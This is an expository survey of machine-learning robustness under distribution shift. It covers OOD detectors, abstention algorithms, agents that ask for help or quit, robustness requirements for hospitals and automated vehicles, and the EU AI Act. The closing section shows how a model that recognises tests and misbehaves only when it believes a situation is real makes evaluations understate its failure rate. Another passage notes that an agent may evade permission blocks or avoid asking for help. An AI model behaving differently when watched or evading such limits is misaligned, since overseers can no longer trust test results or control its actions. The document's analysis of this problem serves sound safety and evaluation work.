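Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, connected this idea from research on fairness with density shift. Statisticians usually adjust for a new population by estimating its density ratio and reweighting the data, which they have to repeat for each population. Kim and colleagues instead train one predictor that gives accurate averages for many populations, including ones nobody has sampled yet. The main reason it works fits in one line. If the rule stays the same and $w$ is the density ratio, then

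$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{use}}[Y-f(X)]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[w(X)\,(Y-f(X))\big],$$

and if $w$ belongs to $\mathcal{C}$, multi-accuracy keeps the right-hand side within $\alpha$ of zero. As *HappyMap* (2023) explains, if $w$ is not in $\mathcal{C}$, the predictor still does about as well as reweighting with the best function in the class.

The tolerance has to be strict for small groups. Suppose $\mathcal{C}$ contains only one function for bedside images and one for all others, each equal to 1 on its own group and 0 elsewhere. In the epidemic, their weights are 25 and 0.51, so the predicted average can be off by up to $25.5\alpha$. To predict the share of sick patients to within one percentage point, the developer needs $\alpha$ below 0.0004, and measuring such small deviations takes a lot of data.

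An accurate average can also hide poor individual predictions. A model that gives every bedside patient a probability of 60% would satisfy both conditions for that group but be useless for deciding whom to treat. Later work extends the approach beyond averages. *HappyMap* applies it to individual predictions and their uncertainty on unseen populations, and *Multi-CATE* (2024) applies it to treatment effects. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) gives conditions under which multicalibration itself partly carries over to the new population. Kim and colleagues' guarantee covers the epidemic. It does not cover a new diagnostic guideline, which changes the rule, or the neonatal ward, where the density ratio is undefined.

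## Can a model recognise unfamiliar inputs and decline to act?

Training on the adult archive can't guarantee how well the classifier will perform in the neonatal ward, but the hospital could set a weaker requirement there. The classifier would only have to detect that a newborn's X-ray is unfamiliar and leave it to a doctor, which researchers call abstention.

### How detectors score an input

An OOD detector gives each input a score and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. Developers often take the score from a classifier they already have. For example, they may use the classifier's confidence, which is its largest class probability, and treat low confidence as a sign that the input is unfamiliar.

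Another option is distance. Before a network picks a class, it turns the image into a list of internal features $e(x)$. The developer calculates the mean $\mu_c$ of these features for each class $c$, and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The distance of a new image is then

$$D(x)=\min_c\,(e(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(e(x)-\mu_c).$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ adjusts for how much each feature normally varies. If the features are uncorrelated, a deviation of 5 adds 25 to the distance when the feature has a standard deviation of 1, but only 0.25 when it has a standard deviation of 10.

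A third option is to train a generative model, which estimates the density $p(x)$ of the training distribution, and to flag inputs where the density is low.

Researchers test a detector on a mixture of ordinary test images and images from another collection. They usually report the AUC, the probability that the detector rates a random unfamiliar image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. The result depends heavily on how they prepare the images. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) describes a detector that had an AUC of 0.999 for telling CIFAR-10 from celebrity faces when its developers enlarged the small CIFAR-10 pictures to match the faces. When they shrank the faces instead, the AUC fell to 0.502, about chance. The detector had apparently picked up the blur that enlargement causes.

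### Do the scores measure unfamiliarity?

A network does not need to learn what distinguishes cats and dogs from an aeroplane in order to tell cats from dogs. If an aeroplane shares the features that separate cats from dogs, the network may confidently classify it as a cat. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) use examples like this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* to argue that common detectors are wrong in principle, because they do not measure whether an input came from a different distribution. Confidence-based detectors measure how sure the classifier is about which known class to choose, and distance-based detectors measure whether the input's features are unusual.

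Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped with those of cats, and the distance score had an AUC of only 0.537. The researchers also trained a linear classifier on the features of both the ordinary and the unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector has. Even with the largest network, pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUC on a difficult test was more than 0.05 below perfect. They call this shortfall irreducible, which is a little too strong, because a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

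Some features separate familiar from unfamiliar images, but which ones work depends on the unfamiliar images. Choosing the best features for each collection of unfamiliar images raised the AUC of the distance score by more than 10 percentage points on average. The best features for one collection made detection worse on others, so a developer can't choose them without knowing which unfamiliar images the model will receive.

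A classifier can be uncertain about familiar inputs and confident about unfamiliar ones. Ordinary photographs that show several objects make it uncertain, and confidence-type scores distinguished these from unfamiliar photographs with an AUC of only about 0.6. When Li and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of ordinary images, it also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones, on average over 14 networks.

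The usual remedies have drawbacks. In outlier exposure, developers train the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on a collection of unrelated images. This improved detection of unfamiliar inputs on most tests, but accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10%. Another remedy is to add a class for "anything else". One network was trained to classify keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice.

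Developers also train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Li and colleagues object that with unlimited training data the uncertainty about the right model would vanish, although unfamiliar inputs would still exist. But this assumes that enough data would single out one model, and in the red-pixel example no amount of training data could. A method that kept both rules from that example would detect their disagreement on yellow pixels. In practice, though, a handful of trained networks includes only a few of the possible rival models.

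A doctor arguably cares much more about whether the diagnosis is wrong than whether the image came from a different distribution, so uncertainty about the answer may be the right thing to measure. Plaut reports in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that, in 15 language models tested on five sets of multiple-choice questions, the probability a model gave its answer helped predict whether the answer was correct, and did so better in more capable models. In models fine-tuned for chat, these probabilities were poorly calibrated, so developers could use them to rank answers but not read them as chances of being right. These results are encouraging for ordinary questions, but a model that has learned the wrong rule can still assign high probability to a wrong answer.

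### Density and newer detectors

A detector can flag inputs that have low density under the training distribution, but density depends on the scale used to measure the input. Suppose a detector uses only an image's average brightness, and the developer replaces each brightness with its percentile among the training images. Percentiles are spread evenly, so every value now has the same density, and the detector can't rank any image below another even if its density model is perfect. Li and colleagues point out that the ratio $p(x\mid\text{OOD})/p(x)$ doesn't change under such conversions, but calculating it requires knowing the distribution of the unfamiliar inputs.

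They also give a case in which a worse density model detects unfamiliar inputs better. Ordinary values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones a normal distribution with mean 2, both with variance 1. The correct density is highest at 0 and equal at $-2$ and $2$, so those two values get the same score, and the AUC is 0.86. A model that wrongly places the mean at a very large negative number gives larger values lower density, and its AUC is 0.92.

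Density can fail badly as a way to detect unfamiliar images. Bomatter and colleagues found that a generative model of CIFAR-10 usually gave house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10's own test images, so the AUC for detecting the house numbers was 0.105. Their alternative uses the same kind of model but doesn't score images by density. The model learns to turn random noise into images, and they run it backwards to turn an image into noise. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels becomes 3,072 numbers, which should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution if the image is ordinary. One test checks whether the numbers have the right distribution, and another checks for patterns among them. The image's score is its rank among ordinary images on whichever test ranks it as more unusual.

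This method raised the AUC for house numbers to 0.946. For celebrity faces the AUC was 0.671, better than the alternatives but too low for a hospital to rely on. The method also gave high scores to some ordinary pictures with large plain backgrounds. A developer can use a held-out set of ordinary images to fix the false-alarm rate in advance, but this doesn't limit how many unfamiliar images the detector misses.

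Researchers are also looking for signs of unfamiliarity inside language models. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Their score for an activity vector $x$ is

$$F(x)=\frac{\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2}{s}+\sum_i z_i\log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}.$$

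The first term is the autoencoder's error in reconstructing $x$, divided by its typical error $s$. In the second term, $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $p_i$ is how often it is active in training. A feature active 1% of the time gets a weight of 4.6, and one active half the time gets a weight of zero.

In a small model trained on children's stories without typing errors, the number of active features rose by nearly 30% when every word contained one error. Larger models lost accuracy on the MMLU test when just 5% of the words contained errors. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0%, and GPT-5-thinking-nano fell from 91.3% to 86.5%. Most of GPT-5-thinking-nano's reasoning suggested that it had detected the errors, so recognising an unusual input did not prevent the loss.

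Any detector that looks at one input at a time has limits that better scores can't remove. If it accepts any inputs, it will miss a new distribution that produces only those. It also can't reliably recognise a density shift. In the epidemic, bedside images rise from 2% to half of the total, but each one looks the same as before. A detector that flags every bedside image raises a false alarm on 2% of the old images and misses half of the new ones, and no single-input detector can bring the sum of those two rates below 52%. A collection of new images, however, would reveal the change.

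### Declining where rival rules disagree

Such a collection makes a much stronger guarantee possible. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, give the learner $n$ labelled examples from the training distribution $P$ and $n$ unlabelled inputs from the distribution in use, $Q$, which can be anything. The learner returns a classifier $h$ and a set $S$ of inputs that it will answer. If $f$ is the correct rule, two quantities should be small:

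$$\text{err}_Q=P_Q\big(h(x)\ne f(x)\text{ and }x\in S\big),\qquad \text{rej}_P=P_P(x\notin S).$$

The first is the share of inputs in use that the classifier answers wrongly. The second is the share of ordinary inputs that it declines. Without a limit on the second, a learner could succeed by never answering. The algorithm, called Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train $h$ by ERM.
2. Among the candidate rules that agree with $h$ on every training example, find the one that contradicts $h$ on the most new inputs that $h$ would still answer.
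3. If these make up more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the new inputs, decline every input on which the two rules differ, and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Suppose a blood reading is normal inside some unknown interval and abnormal outside it. The training data contain normal readings from 3 to 7, and abnormal ones up to 2 and from 9 upwards, so the upper limit could be anywhere between 7 and 9. If many new patients have readings near 8, another interval that fits the data would classify all of those readings differently from $h$, so the algorithm declines to classify them. It can safely classify readings between 3 and 7, because every interval that fits the data contains them.

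The correct rule $f$ is itself one of the candidates that fit the training data. When the search stops, no such candidate contradicts $h$ on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the new inputs it answers, so $h$ is wrong on at most that share. The algorithm also never declines a training input, and with enough examples it will therefore decline few other inputs from the same distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

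$$\text{err}_Q\le2\varepsilon^*\quad\text{and}\quad\text{rej}_P\le\varepsilon^*,\qquad \varepsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}}+\frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n},$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension of the candidate rules and $\varepsilon^*$ serves as the tolerance in step 3. With $d=10$, a million examples of each kind and $\delta=0.01$, $\varepsilon^*$ is about 3.4%. Halving it takes roughly four times as many examples, compared with twice as many when there is no shift, and for some classes of rules no learner can avoid this. The search declines inputs in at most $1/\varepsilon^*$ rounds, here 29, and each round needs one run of ERM on an artificial dataset.

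Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on handwritten lower-case letters. An existing method that learns when to abstain without seeing the new inputs made very few errors on a mixture that included capitals, but it declined 21% of ordinary lower-case letters. They then imitated an attacker who finds an image that a classifier gets wrong and submits thousands of almost identical copies. The existing method answered these wrongly because no single copy looks suspicious. A simple version of their algorithm, which learns to distinguish the new inputs from the training data, could keep both errors and refusals low.

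### When the guarantee permits almost no answers

The two-worlds argument applies only to learners that must answer. A learner that declines to label a cat image with a yellow pixel makes no error in either world. Ben-David and Urner's result on the number of examples needed also concerns learners that must answer.

But the guarantee holds only if the correct rule is among the candidates and stays the same. In Ben-David and colleagues' example, Rejectron would learn from the odd numbers to answer 0. No threshold that fits the odd numbers gives a different answer on more than one even number, so Rejectron would answer nearly all the even numbers wrongly. The guarantee is also weaker when no candidate fits the labels perfectly. If the best rule errs on 2% of inputs in both distributions, no learner can guarantee that the error rate in use and the rate of refusing ordinary inputs will both stay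 below 5%.

The theorem doesn't directly limit how many inputs the classifier declines in use. Goldwasser and colleagues bound this share by

$$\text{rej}_Q\le\text{rej}_P+\lVert P-Q\rVert_{TV},$$

where the total variation distance $\lVert P-Q\rVert_{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set. It is 0.48 for the epidemic, so with $\text{rej}_P=3.4\%$ the classifier might decline 51% of the images. If no input is more than 25 times as common in use, the share is also at most $25\,\text{rej}_P$, which is 2.5% if the classifier declines only one ordinary image in 1,000.

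For the neonatal ward, the distance is 1 and the bound allows the classifier to decline every newborn. Whether it does depends on the candidates. If they are few and simple, they may all agree on most newborns, and the classifier can answer for those. If they include the many ways a large network could treat newborns differently from adults, at least one candidate will contradict any answer. The classifier then has to decline every newborn, which satisfies the guarantee but gives the hospital only a warning.

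The error bound is weaker than it may seem, because $\text{err}_Q$ is a share of all inputs in use, including those the classifier declines. If the classifier declines 90% of inputs and answers 6.8% of all inputs wrongly, it satisfies the bound with $\varepsilon^*=3.4\%$, but 68% of its answers are wrong.

A learner could instead accept or reject the new setting as a whole. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) require that if such a learner accepts, its classifier must, with high probability, have an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ in use. The learner must also accept with high probability when the inputs in use have the same distribution as in training. It may reject a harmless shift, so a rejection doesn't prove that the classifier would fail.

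Klivans and colleagues make this change because the task Goldwasser and colleagues set is equivalent to another learning problem that researchers believe to be computationally intractable even for simple classes of rules. Their main method compares moments, which are averages of products of up to $k$ features, such as means, variances and correlations. It rejects if these differ too much between training and use, and otherwise fits a polynomial of degree $k$ to the training data. The number of moments to compare grows from 230 for 20 features and $k=2$ to about 16 billion for 784 pixels and $k=4$.

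They prove that this works for several classes, including decision trees, when the training inputs follow a standard distribution such as the normal distribution. A faster method handles rules that separate the two answers with a flat boundary. For some other classes, including convex regions, any method needs time that grows exponentially with the number of features, even though learning these classes without a shift is faster. X-rays don't follow a normal distribution, so the hospital couldn't use these guarantees directly.

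### Agents that ask for help

An agent can decline to act by handing control to someone else. Plaut and his collaborators tried this in CoinRun, with an agent that had learned to run right instead of collecting the coin. At each step, the agent could follow its own policy or ask for help, in which case a mentor that knew the goal took over for the rest of the level. They compared ways of deciding when to ask, while keeping the rate of asking the same.

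The best rule was for the agent to ask for help with a fixed probability $q$ at each step, regardless of what was on the screen. The second best was to ask when the agent had low confidence in its next action. More elaborate detectors, including ensembles of networks, did no better than choosing levels at random and asking at the start.

Because the agent asks with a fixed probability $q$ at each step, the probability that it has asked at least once after $t$ steps is $1-(1-q)^t$. With $q=1\%$, this is 39% after 50 steps and 99% after 500, so the agent asks most often in levels where it has failed to finish. This helps in CoinRun because missing the coin only wastes time. If touching the end wall killed the agent, the request would often come too late. Plaut suggests that the detectors failed because researchers designed them for more obvious changes than a small yellow object in a new place.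 His group's results come from one game, and all the methods had moderate success at best.

The theory gives a more hopeful result under stronger assumptions. Suppose that an agent must choose between two unknown doors, one of which leads to a high reward forever and the other to none. Trial and error can't help, because the first mistake is permanent. A mentor who demonstrates the right action can. Plaut reports a theorem for agents in environments where mistakes may be irreversible and nobody can restart them. It describes an agent that mostly follows a standard learning algorithm but asks the mentor in states unlike any it has met. Over $T$ steps, let $R(T)$ be the reward it loses compared with the mentor, and $M(T)$ the number of times it asks. Then

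$$\frac{R(T)}{T}\to0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{M(T)}{T}\to0.$$

If both grew like $\sqrt T$, for example, the agent would ask in 1% of the first 10,000 steps but only 0.1% of the first million. An early mistake that forfeits all later reward reduces total reward by an amount proportional to $T$, so the probability of such a mistake also has to approach zero.

The theorem assumes local generalisation, meaning that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar states, but less reliably as they become less similar. The agent must be able to calculate this similarity exactly, which Plaut calls unrealistic. The detectors in CoinRun did poorly at this same task. The possible policies must also be simple enough to learn, and the mentor must always be available. The theorem only guarantees that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor, so the guarantee is weak if the mentor is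 careless.

In a second theorem, the agent has no mentor but can always choose a safe fallback that earns zero. It knows how far each state is from familiar ones, and the reward for acting changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance. If acting earns 1 in a familiar state and the reward can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, acting is safe up to a distance of 0.5 and earns no less than −5 at a distance of 3. The agent can therefore explore outwards without risking a disaster, and its average loss compared with the best policy also approaches zero. The proof requires states to be drawn independently from one distribution.

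### Agents that quit

Language-model agents can quit a task. In a 2025 experiment that Plaut describes, 12 agents, each running a different language model, used tools to work on 144 simulated tasks, and another language model rated each result from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Each agent did every task under three sets of instructions. The first didn't mention quitting. The second added that the agent could quit at any time. The third told it to quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences, or if it lacked the information or knowledge to act safely.

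| Added instruction | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| May quit at any time | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| Must quit in listed situations | +0.40 | −0.03 |

The commercial models gained more safety, 0.64 points on average, but some also lost more helpfulness. An instruction that takes so little effort to add therefore seems worth trying. But the experiment doesn't show that quitting caused the improvement, because the added text also reminded the agents about safety. Plaut plans to compare the instruction with a safety reminder that doesn't mention quitting. The experiment also didn't test whether agents recognise unfamiliar situations, since a risky task can be entirely familiar.

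An agent that pursues a harmful goal might avoid asking or quitting. Plaut accepts this and presents his approach as part of training, in which developers would make the agent uncertain about its objective so that it has a reason to ask. Common tests work against this training because they reward guessing.

### The cost of declining

Unfamiliar inputs are often rare, so most alarms can be false even when a detector is fairly good. If one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 90% of unfamiliar images and 5% of familiar ones, fewer than 2% of the flagged images are unfamiliar. A doctor who has to read more than 50 flagged images to find one that is unfamiliar may stop taking the alarms seriously.

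Refusals also tend to arrive together. Suppose the hospital takes 1,000 X-rays a day and has enough doctors to read 100 that the classifier declines. If it declines 5%, the doctors have only 50 to read. But if an epidemic means that half of the X-rays are taken at the bedside, and the classifier declines all of those, the doctors have 500 to read each day when they are busiest.

Some patients will be delayed more than others. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that a classifier may abstain at different rates for different groups, and that the option to abstain may give developers an excuse not to collect representative data. A classifier that declines to diagnose any newborn won't misdiagnose them, but newborns also get none of the benefit that adult patients do.

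An agent that asks for help may get it too late or not at all. Plaut proposes that the agent wait or follow a cautious fallback policy until someone responds, and argues that developers shouldn't use agents in high-stakes work without at least partial supervision. He expects commercial pressure to lead developers to do so anyway, so he also studies how agents can be cautious without a helper.

Stopping is only safe if nothing gets worse in the meantime. Suppose a wrong action does harm $L$, a right one does none and stopping does harm $C$. Stopping is better if the probability of a wrong action is greater than $C/L$. If missing a case of pneumonia is 50 times as bad as having a doctor read the image, the classifier should decline whenever its chance of error is above 2%. If stopping in the fast lane of a motorway is 60% as bad as a wrong manoeuvre, a self-driving car there should stop only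 if its chance of error is above 60%. In unfamiliar conditions the car may have no reliable estimate of that chance. Slowing down and pulling over would be a better fallback, but the car has to be able to do this in the same unfamiliar conditions that made it uncertain.

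## How should a robustness requirement be written for systems in use?

The buyer of a self-driving car or an X-ray classifier has to decide beforehand where it must work and what it should do elsewhere. If a hospital's contract asks only for a classifier that is "robust to new conditions", the hospital and the seller can disagree in good faith about whether that includes newborns.

### What must stay stable, and under which changes

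Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, define robustness as a relation between a target, which must stay stable, and a modifier, which changes. The domain is the range of changes the target has to withstand, and the tolerance is how far the target may move. If $T$ is the target, $M$ the modifier, $D_M$ the domain and $\alpha_T$ the tolerance, the target is robust if

$$d_T\big(T,\;T\mid do(M=m)\big)\le\alpha_T\quad\text{for every } m\in D_M.$$

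Here $do(M=m)$ means setting the modifier to $m$, and $d_T$ measures how much the target then differs from its starting value. The requirement is met if the target would stay within the tolerance after such a change, even if nobody makes it.

The target is usually a model's performance in use, but it can also be a single prediction or an explanation. A hospital might require that a patient's diagnosis stay the same when the image is rotated by two degrees. Freiesleben and Grote prefer this account to the term "OOD generalisation", which does not specify which distribution the model should generalise to, how much performance it may lose, or whether it must first do well on ordinary data.

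The domain and tolerance resemble Arjovsky's set of environments and tolerated loss, but here the tolerance limits how much performance may change rather than its level. By this definition, a classifier that is wrong 40% of the time everywhere is perfectly robust. Freiesleben and Grote accept that analysing robustness makes sense only for a model that already does well on ordinary data, so a usable requirement must also state a starting level of performance. It should specify which direction of change it limits, because a fall in the error rate is also a change.

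Every condition in the domain counts equally, however unlikely it is. Suppose a classifier's error rate is 6% with each of 19 scanners and 30% with a twentieth. If all 20 are equally common, the average is only 7.2%, but the classifier is robust across them only if the tolerance is at least 24 percentage points. The classifier would be judged less severely if scanners were weighted by how often they will be used, but developers often lack those probabilities, as they do when averaging over Arjovsky's environments.

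### The hospital's requirement with numbers

Suppose the hospital wants to prepare for an epidemic and plans to buy one of two new scanners. It could replace "robust to new conditions" with the following:

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Target | The share of all images that the classifier answers wrongly |
| Starting level | At most 6% with the present scanner and mix of patients |
| Modifiers | The share of bedside images, and the scanner |
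| Domain | Bedside images make up 0% to 50% of the total; the present scanner or either of two named new ones; adults only; the present diagnostic guideline |
| Tolerance | A rise of at most 3 percentage points, to 9% |
| Limit on abstention | The classifier declines at most 10% of images anywhere in the domain |
| Outside the domain | A doctor reads the image |

Let $b$ be the share of bedside images, and let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the shares of standing and bedside images that the classifier answers wrongly with a given scanner. The target is then

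$$(1-b)\,e_1+b\,e_2,$$

which is a straight line in $b$, so its highest value is at one end of the range. The hospital therefore has to measure only two error rates for each scanner, six in all, provided that the images of each kind don't change in other ways.

Suppose the classifier's error rate on images from one of the new scanners is 7% for standing patients and 12% for bedside patients. If half of the images are taken at the bedside, the overall error rate is 9.5%, so the classifier fails the requirement. It would pass if bedside images made up no more than 40% of the total. The hospital could have the classifier retrained, or narrow the domain for this scanner and send the extra bedside images to doctors.

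The hospital also has to decide how much evidence it wants. If it measured those two error rates on 1,000 images each, the 95% interval for the total would run from about 8.2% to 10.8%. The 9% limit lies inside this interval, so the hospital couldn't tell from the test whether the classifier meets it. Under a strict requirement, the upper end of the interval would have to be below 9%, which gives the seller a reason to supply more test images.

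Without the limit on abstention, a classifier that never answered would pass. Freiesleben and Grote mention a model for diabetic eye disease that matched certified ophthalmologists in training but, in a field study in Thailand, could not grade many of the photographs because of poor lighting. With both limits in place, at most 10% of the classifier's answers can be wrong (9% out of 90%).

The hospital may also overlook a modifier. Freiesleben and Grote suggest asking whether conditions will change over time, whether anyone will adapt to the model to defeat it, and whether the model itself will change its surroundings. For example, if a hospital uses predictions to decide who gets treated first, some high-risk patients may go elsewhere, and the mix of patients will then no longer match the training data.

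### Automated driving

Developers of automated vehicles already declare a domain. SAE International's *SAE J3016* (2021), a standard developed with the International Organization for Standardization, calls it the operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, defines it as the conditions under which a driving system is "specifically designed to function". These conditions can include restrictions on weather, place and time of day. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that operates only within a defined area, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph.

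Under guidance from the University of York, a developer should demonstrate that the vehicle drives safely in the defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state or hands control back to a driver. A developer who cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough in those conditions may have to restrict them further, as the hospital could do with its new scanner.

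The safe state is called a minimal risk condition. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* describes it as a "stable, stopped condition" and says its form depends on the circumstances. A car with a minor sensor fault on a motorway might move to the hard shoulder and stop gently, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward sensor might halt at once.

Whether the vehicle has to reach this state by itself depends on its level of automation in J3016. A Level 3 system drives within its domain but relies on a person who is ready to take over. Connected Automated Driving's *Dynamic driving task fallback* notes that such a system may be able to stop itself if the road has a clear shoulder but not if it has none. A Level 4 system has to stop itself whenever a stop is needed.

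The term is still vague about what counts as safe. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) pointed out that a stop in an active lane, on a wide shoulder or in front of a hospital's emergency department might qualify, depending on the circumstances, and proposed ranking such stops. Under a proposed text for the United Nations rules on automated driving, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle should be fully stopped with the parking brake on, but the text does not specify how it should reach that state.

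J3016 defines terms but is not binding. The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted binding requirements on 24 June 2026, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers have to show that their systems do not pose an unreasonable risk. They do this with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Because "unreasonable" is not a numerical tolerance, the manufacturer has to argue for one and the authority has to judge it.

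A vehicle can check some limits of its domain without recognising anything unusual on camera. With a clock and a satellite receiver, it can tell whether it is daytime and whether it is inside its area. Similarly, the hospital's software can read each patient's age from the record and send every newborn's X-ray to a doctor, without an OOD detector. Conditions such as fair weather or good lane markings are harder to check because the vehicle has to perceive them.

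A declared domain also contains regions where data are sparse. A lorry lying on its side in the permitted area in daylight is inside the domain of the 25 mph vehicle, even if the training data contain no such scene. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that, in addition to testing before approval, the draft UN rules therefore required manufacturers to monitor vehicles in service, report safety-relevant events to the authorities and use what they learn to refine their hazard analysis.

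### The duties in the EU AI Act

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment. The article allows backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this, but doesn't require a safe stop.

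These words specify no domain and no numerical tolerance. That is partly unavoidable, because the same article covers many kinds of system, and the right tolerance for a medical classifier would make little sense for a system that sorts job applications. But "as resilient as possible" sets a standard of effort, and a provider and an authority can easily disagree about what was possible.

The European Commission's *Article 13* supplies some of what is missing by requiring providers to state, in the instructions for use, the system's intended purpose, the accuracy and robustness against which they tested it, and any "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect that accuracy or robustness. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover performance on specific groups of people and specifications for the input data.

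For the hospital, these instructions could contain most of the table above. A seller that had tested only on adults would have to say so if it could foresee that the classifier might do worse on children. But the instructions don't have to cover circumstances that nobody foresaw, and disclosure alone does not limit how far accuracy may fall.

The duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometric identification. For AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, it moved the date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The hospital's classifier, as a medical device, would probably belong to this second group. The EU delayed the duties partly because the technical standards meant to help providers comply were late.

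Systems on the market before these dates come under the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This exemption is poorly suited to distribution shift, because a classifier can become unreliable when the patients or scanners it is used with change, even if its design does not.

The Act has separate provisions for general-purpose models. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in the robustness rules for both kinds of system and call for the legal terms to match machine-learning research more closely.

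### When nobody can list the domain

An assistant built on a large language model receives requests of every kind, so its developer can't list the conditions of use. Driving standards include a similar case, Level 5 systems, which can drive anywhere. iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles* gives their operational design domain as "unlimited". Freiesleben and Grote think that universal domains generally make little sense, because every model performs worse on some distributions. A requirement for general-purpose AI therefore has to set a standard weaker than correctness or cover only some inputs.

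Some AI safety researchers would ask for acceptable behaviour everywhere. An agent that misreads an unfamiliar invoice has made a mistake, but one that pays a large sum on the strength of its reading, without asking anyone, has done something unacceptable. This is a weaker demand because several actions may be acceptable where only one is correct. Let $W$ be the set of worlds that the training data can't rule out, and let $A_w(x)$ be the set of acceptable actions for input $x$ in world $w$. A learner can be sure of acting acceptably if these sets have at least one action in common:

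$$\bigcap_{w\in W}A_w(x)\neq\varnothing.$$

For the cat with a yellow pixel, no label is correct in both worlds, but declining to answer may be acceptable in both.

An example from Plaut shows what this leaves unsettled. A robot learns to make coffee on a surface that holds only mugs and ingredients. When the robot is put into use, there is also a vase on the surface. Breaking it could be bad, good or neutral, and the training data fit all three. Reaching round the vase, or asking someone, seems acceptable in each case. But the data also fit a world in which late coffee is worse than a broken vase, and there neither action may be acceptable. People would rule out that world immediately, using knowledge that the robot's training did not supply. Developers can add vases to the training data, but Plaut argues that they can't cover every situation, partly because the world keeps changing. He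 concludes that the robot should ask for help, with the limits described in the previous section.

Supporters of the weaker demand can reply that meeting it takes much less information than behaving correctly. A rule against breaking things without permission covers vases, laptops and objects that nobody has invented yet, whereas correct behaviour depends on what each object is worth. A robot controlled by a language model could also draw on a great deal of text about how people treat vases. This reply is fairly convincing for household objects, but weaker for situations that are new to people or that they disagree about, because the text gives little guidance there.

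Some researchers define acceptable behaviour as trying to do what people want. A model may act well for the wrong reasons, so a developer can't check this from its actions alone and would have to examine its internal reasoning and decide which reasoning is acceptable. These researchers would also accept a requirement that covers only inputs reasonably likely to occur in practice. Such a requirement is easier to meet but may exclude rare emergencies.

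A developer could instead require correct answers only in regions it can sample, such as everyday questions and routine programming. Critics object that this leaves out the failures that matter most. Suppose one in 100,000 of an agent's requests is unusual, and a mistake costs €10 million on an unusual request and €1 on an ordinary one. If the agent errs on 1% of each kind, the expected loss per request is about €0.01 from ordinary requests and €1 from unusual ones. A requirement that covers only ordinary requests then leaves out 99% of the expected loss.

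Mentioning unusual requests in a requirement doesn't produce any evidence about them. A promise that nobody can test may even do harm if it leads customers to use the agent where they would otherwise have been careful. The developer can instead limit the damage by restricting the agent's permissions, which can be listed even though its inputs may be impossible to list. If software outside the model blocks every payment above €100, a mistake on an unusual request costs at most €100, and the expected loss from such requests falls to a thousandth of a cent per request.

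Limiting the agent's permissions works for losses that consist of payments. It does less to prevent harmful advice, which the agent can give without special permission, and it fails if the agent finds a way around the block. Someone also has to approve the larger payments, which makes the agent less useful. The critics are right that a requirement covering only the sampled region is too narrow, but a limit on permissions covers at least some of the rest and can be checked.

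### When a model recognises the test

Even inside a sampled region, test results apply to use only if the model behaves the same way in both, and a model that recognises tests may not. Suppose a model acts unacceptably in 1% of the cases it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it never recognises a test, 300 tests will reveal at least one failure about 95% of the time. If it recognises 99% of tests, only one test in 10,000 will produce a failure on average, and 3,000 tests will reveal no failures 74% of the time. The developer would then use the usual calculation for tests without failures and report a failure rate of at most 0.1%, when the true rate in use is 1%.

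More tests of the same kind would eventually produce a failure, but the estimated failure rate would settle at 0.01% rather than 1%. The tests sample the model's behaviour only under test conditions, and the model can detect a feature that distinguishes those conditions from use.

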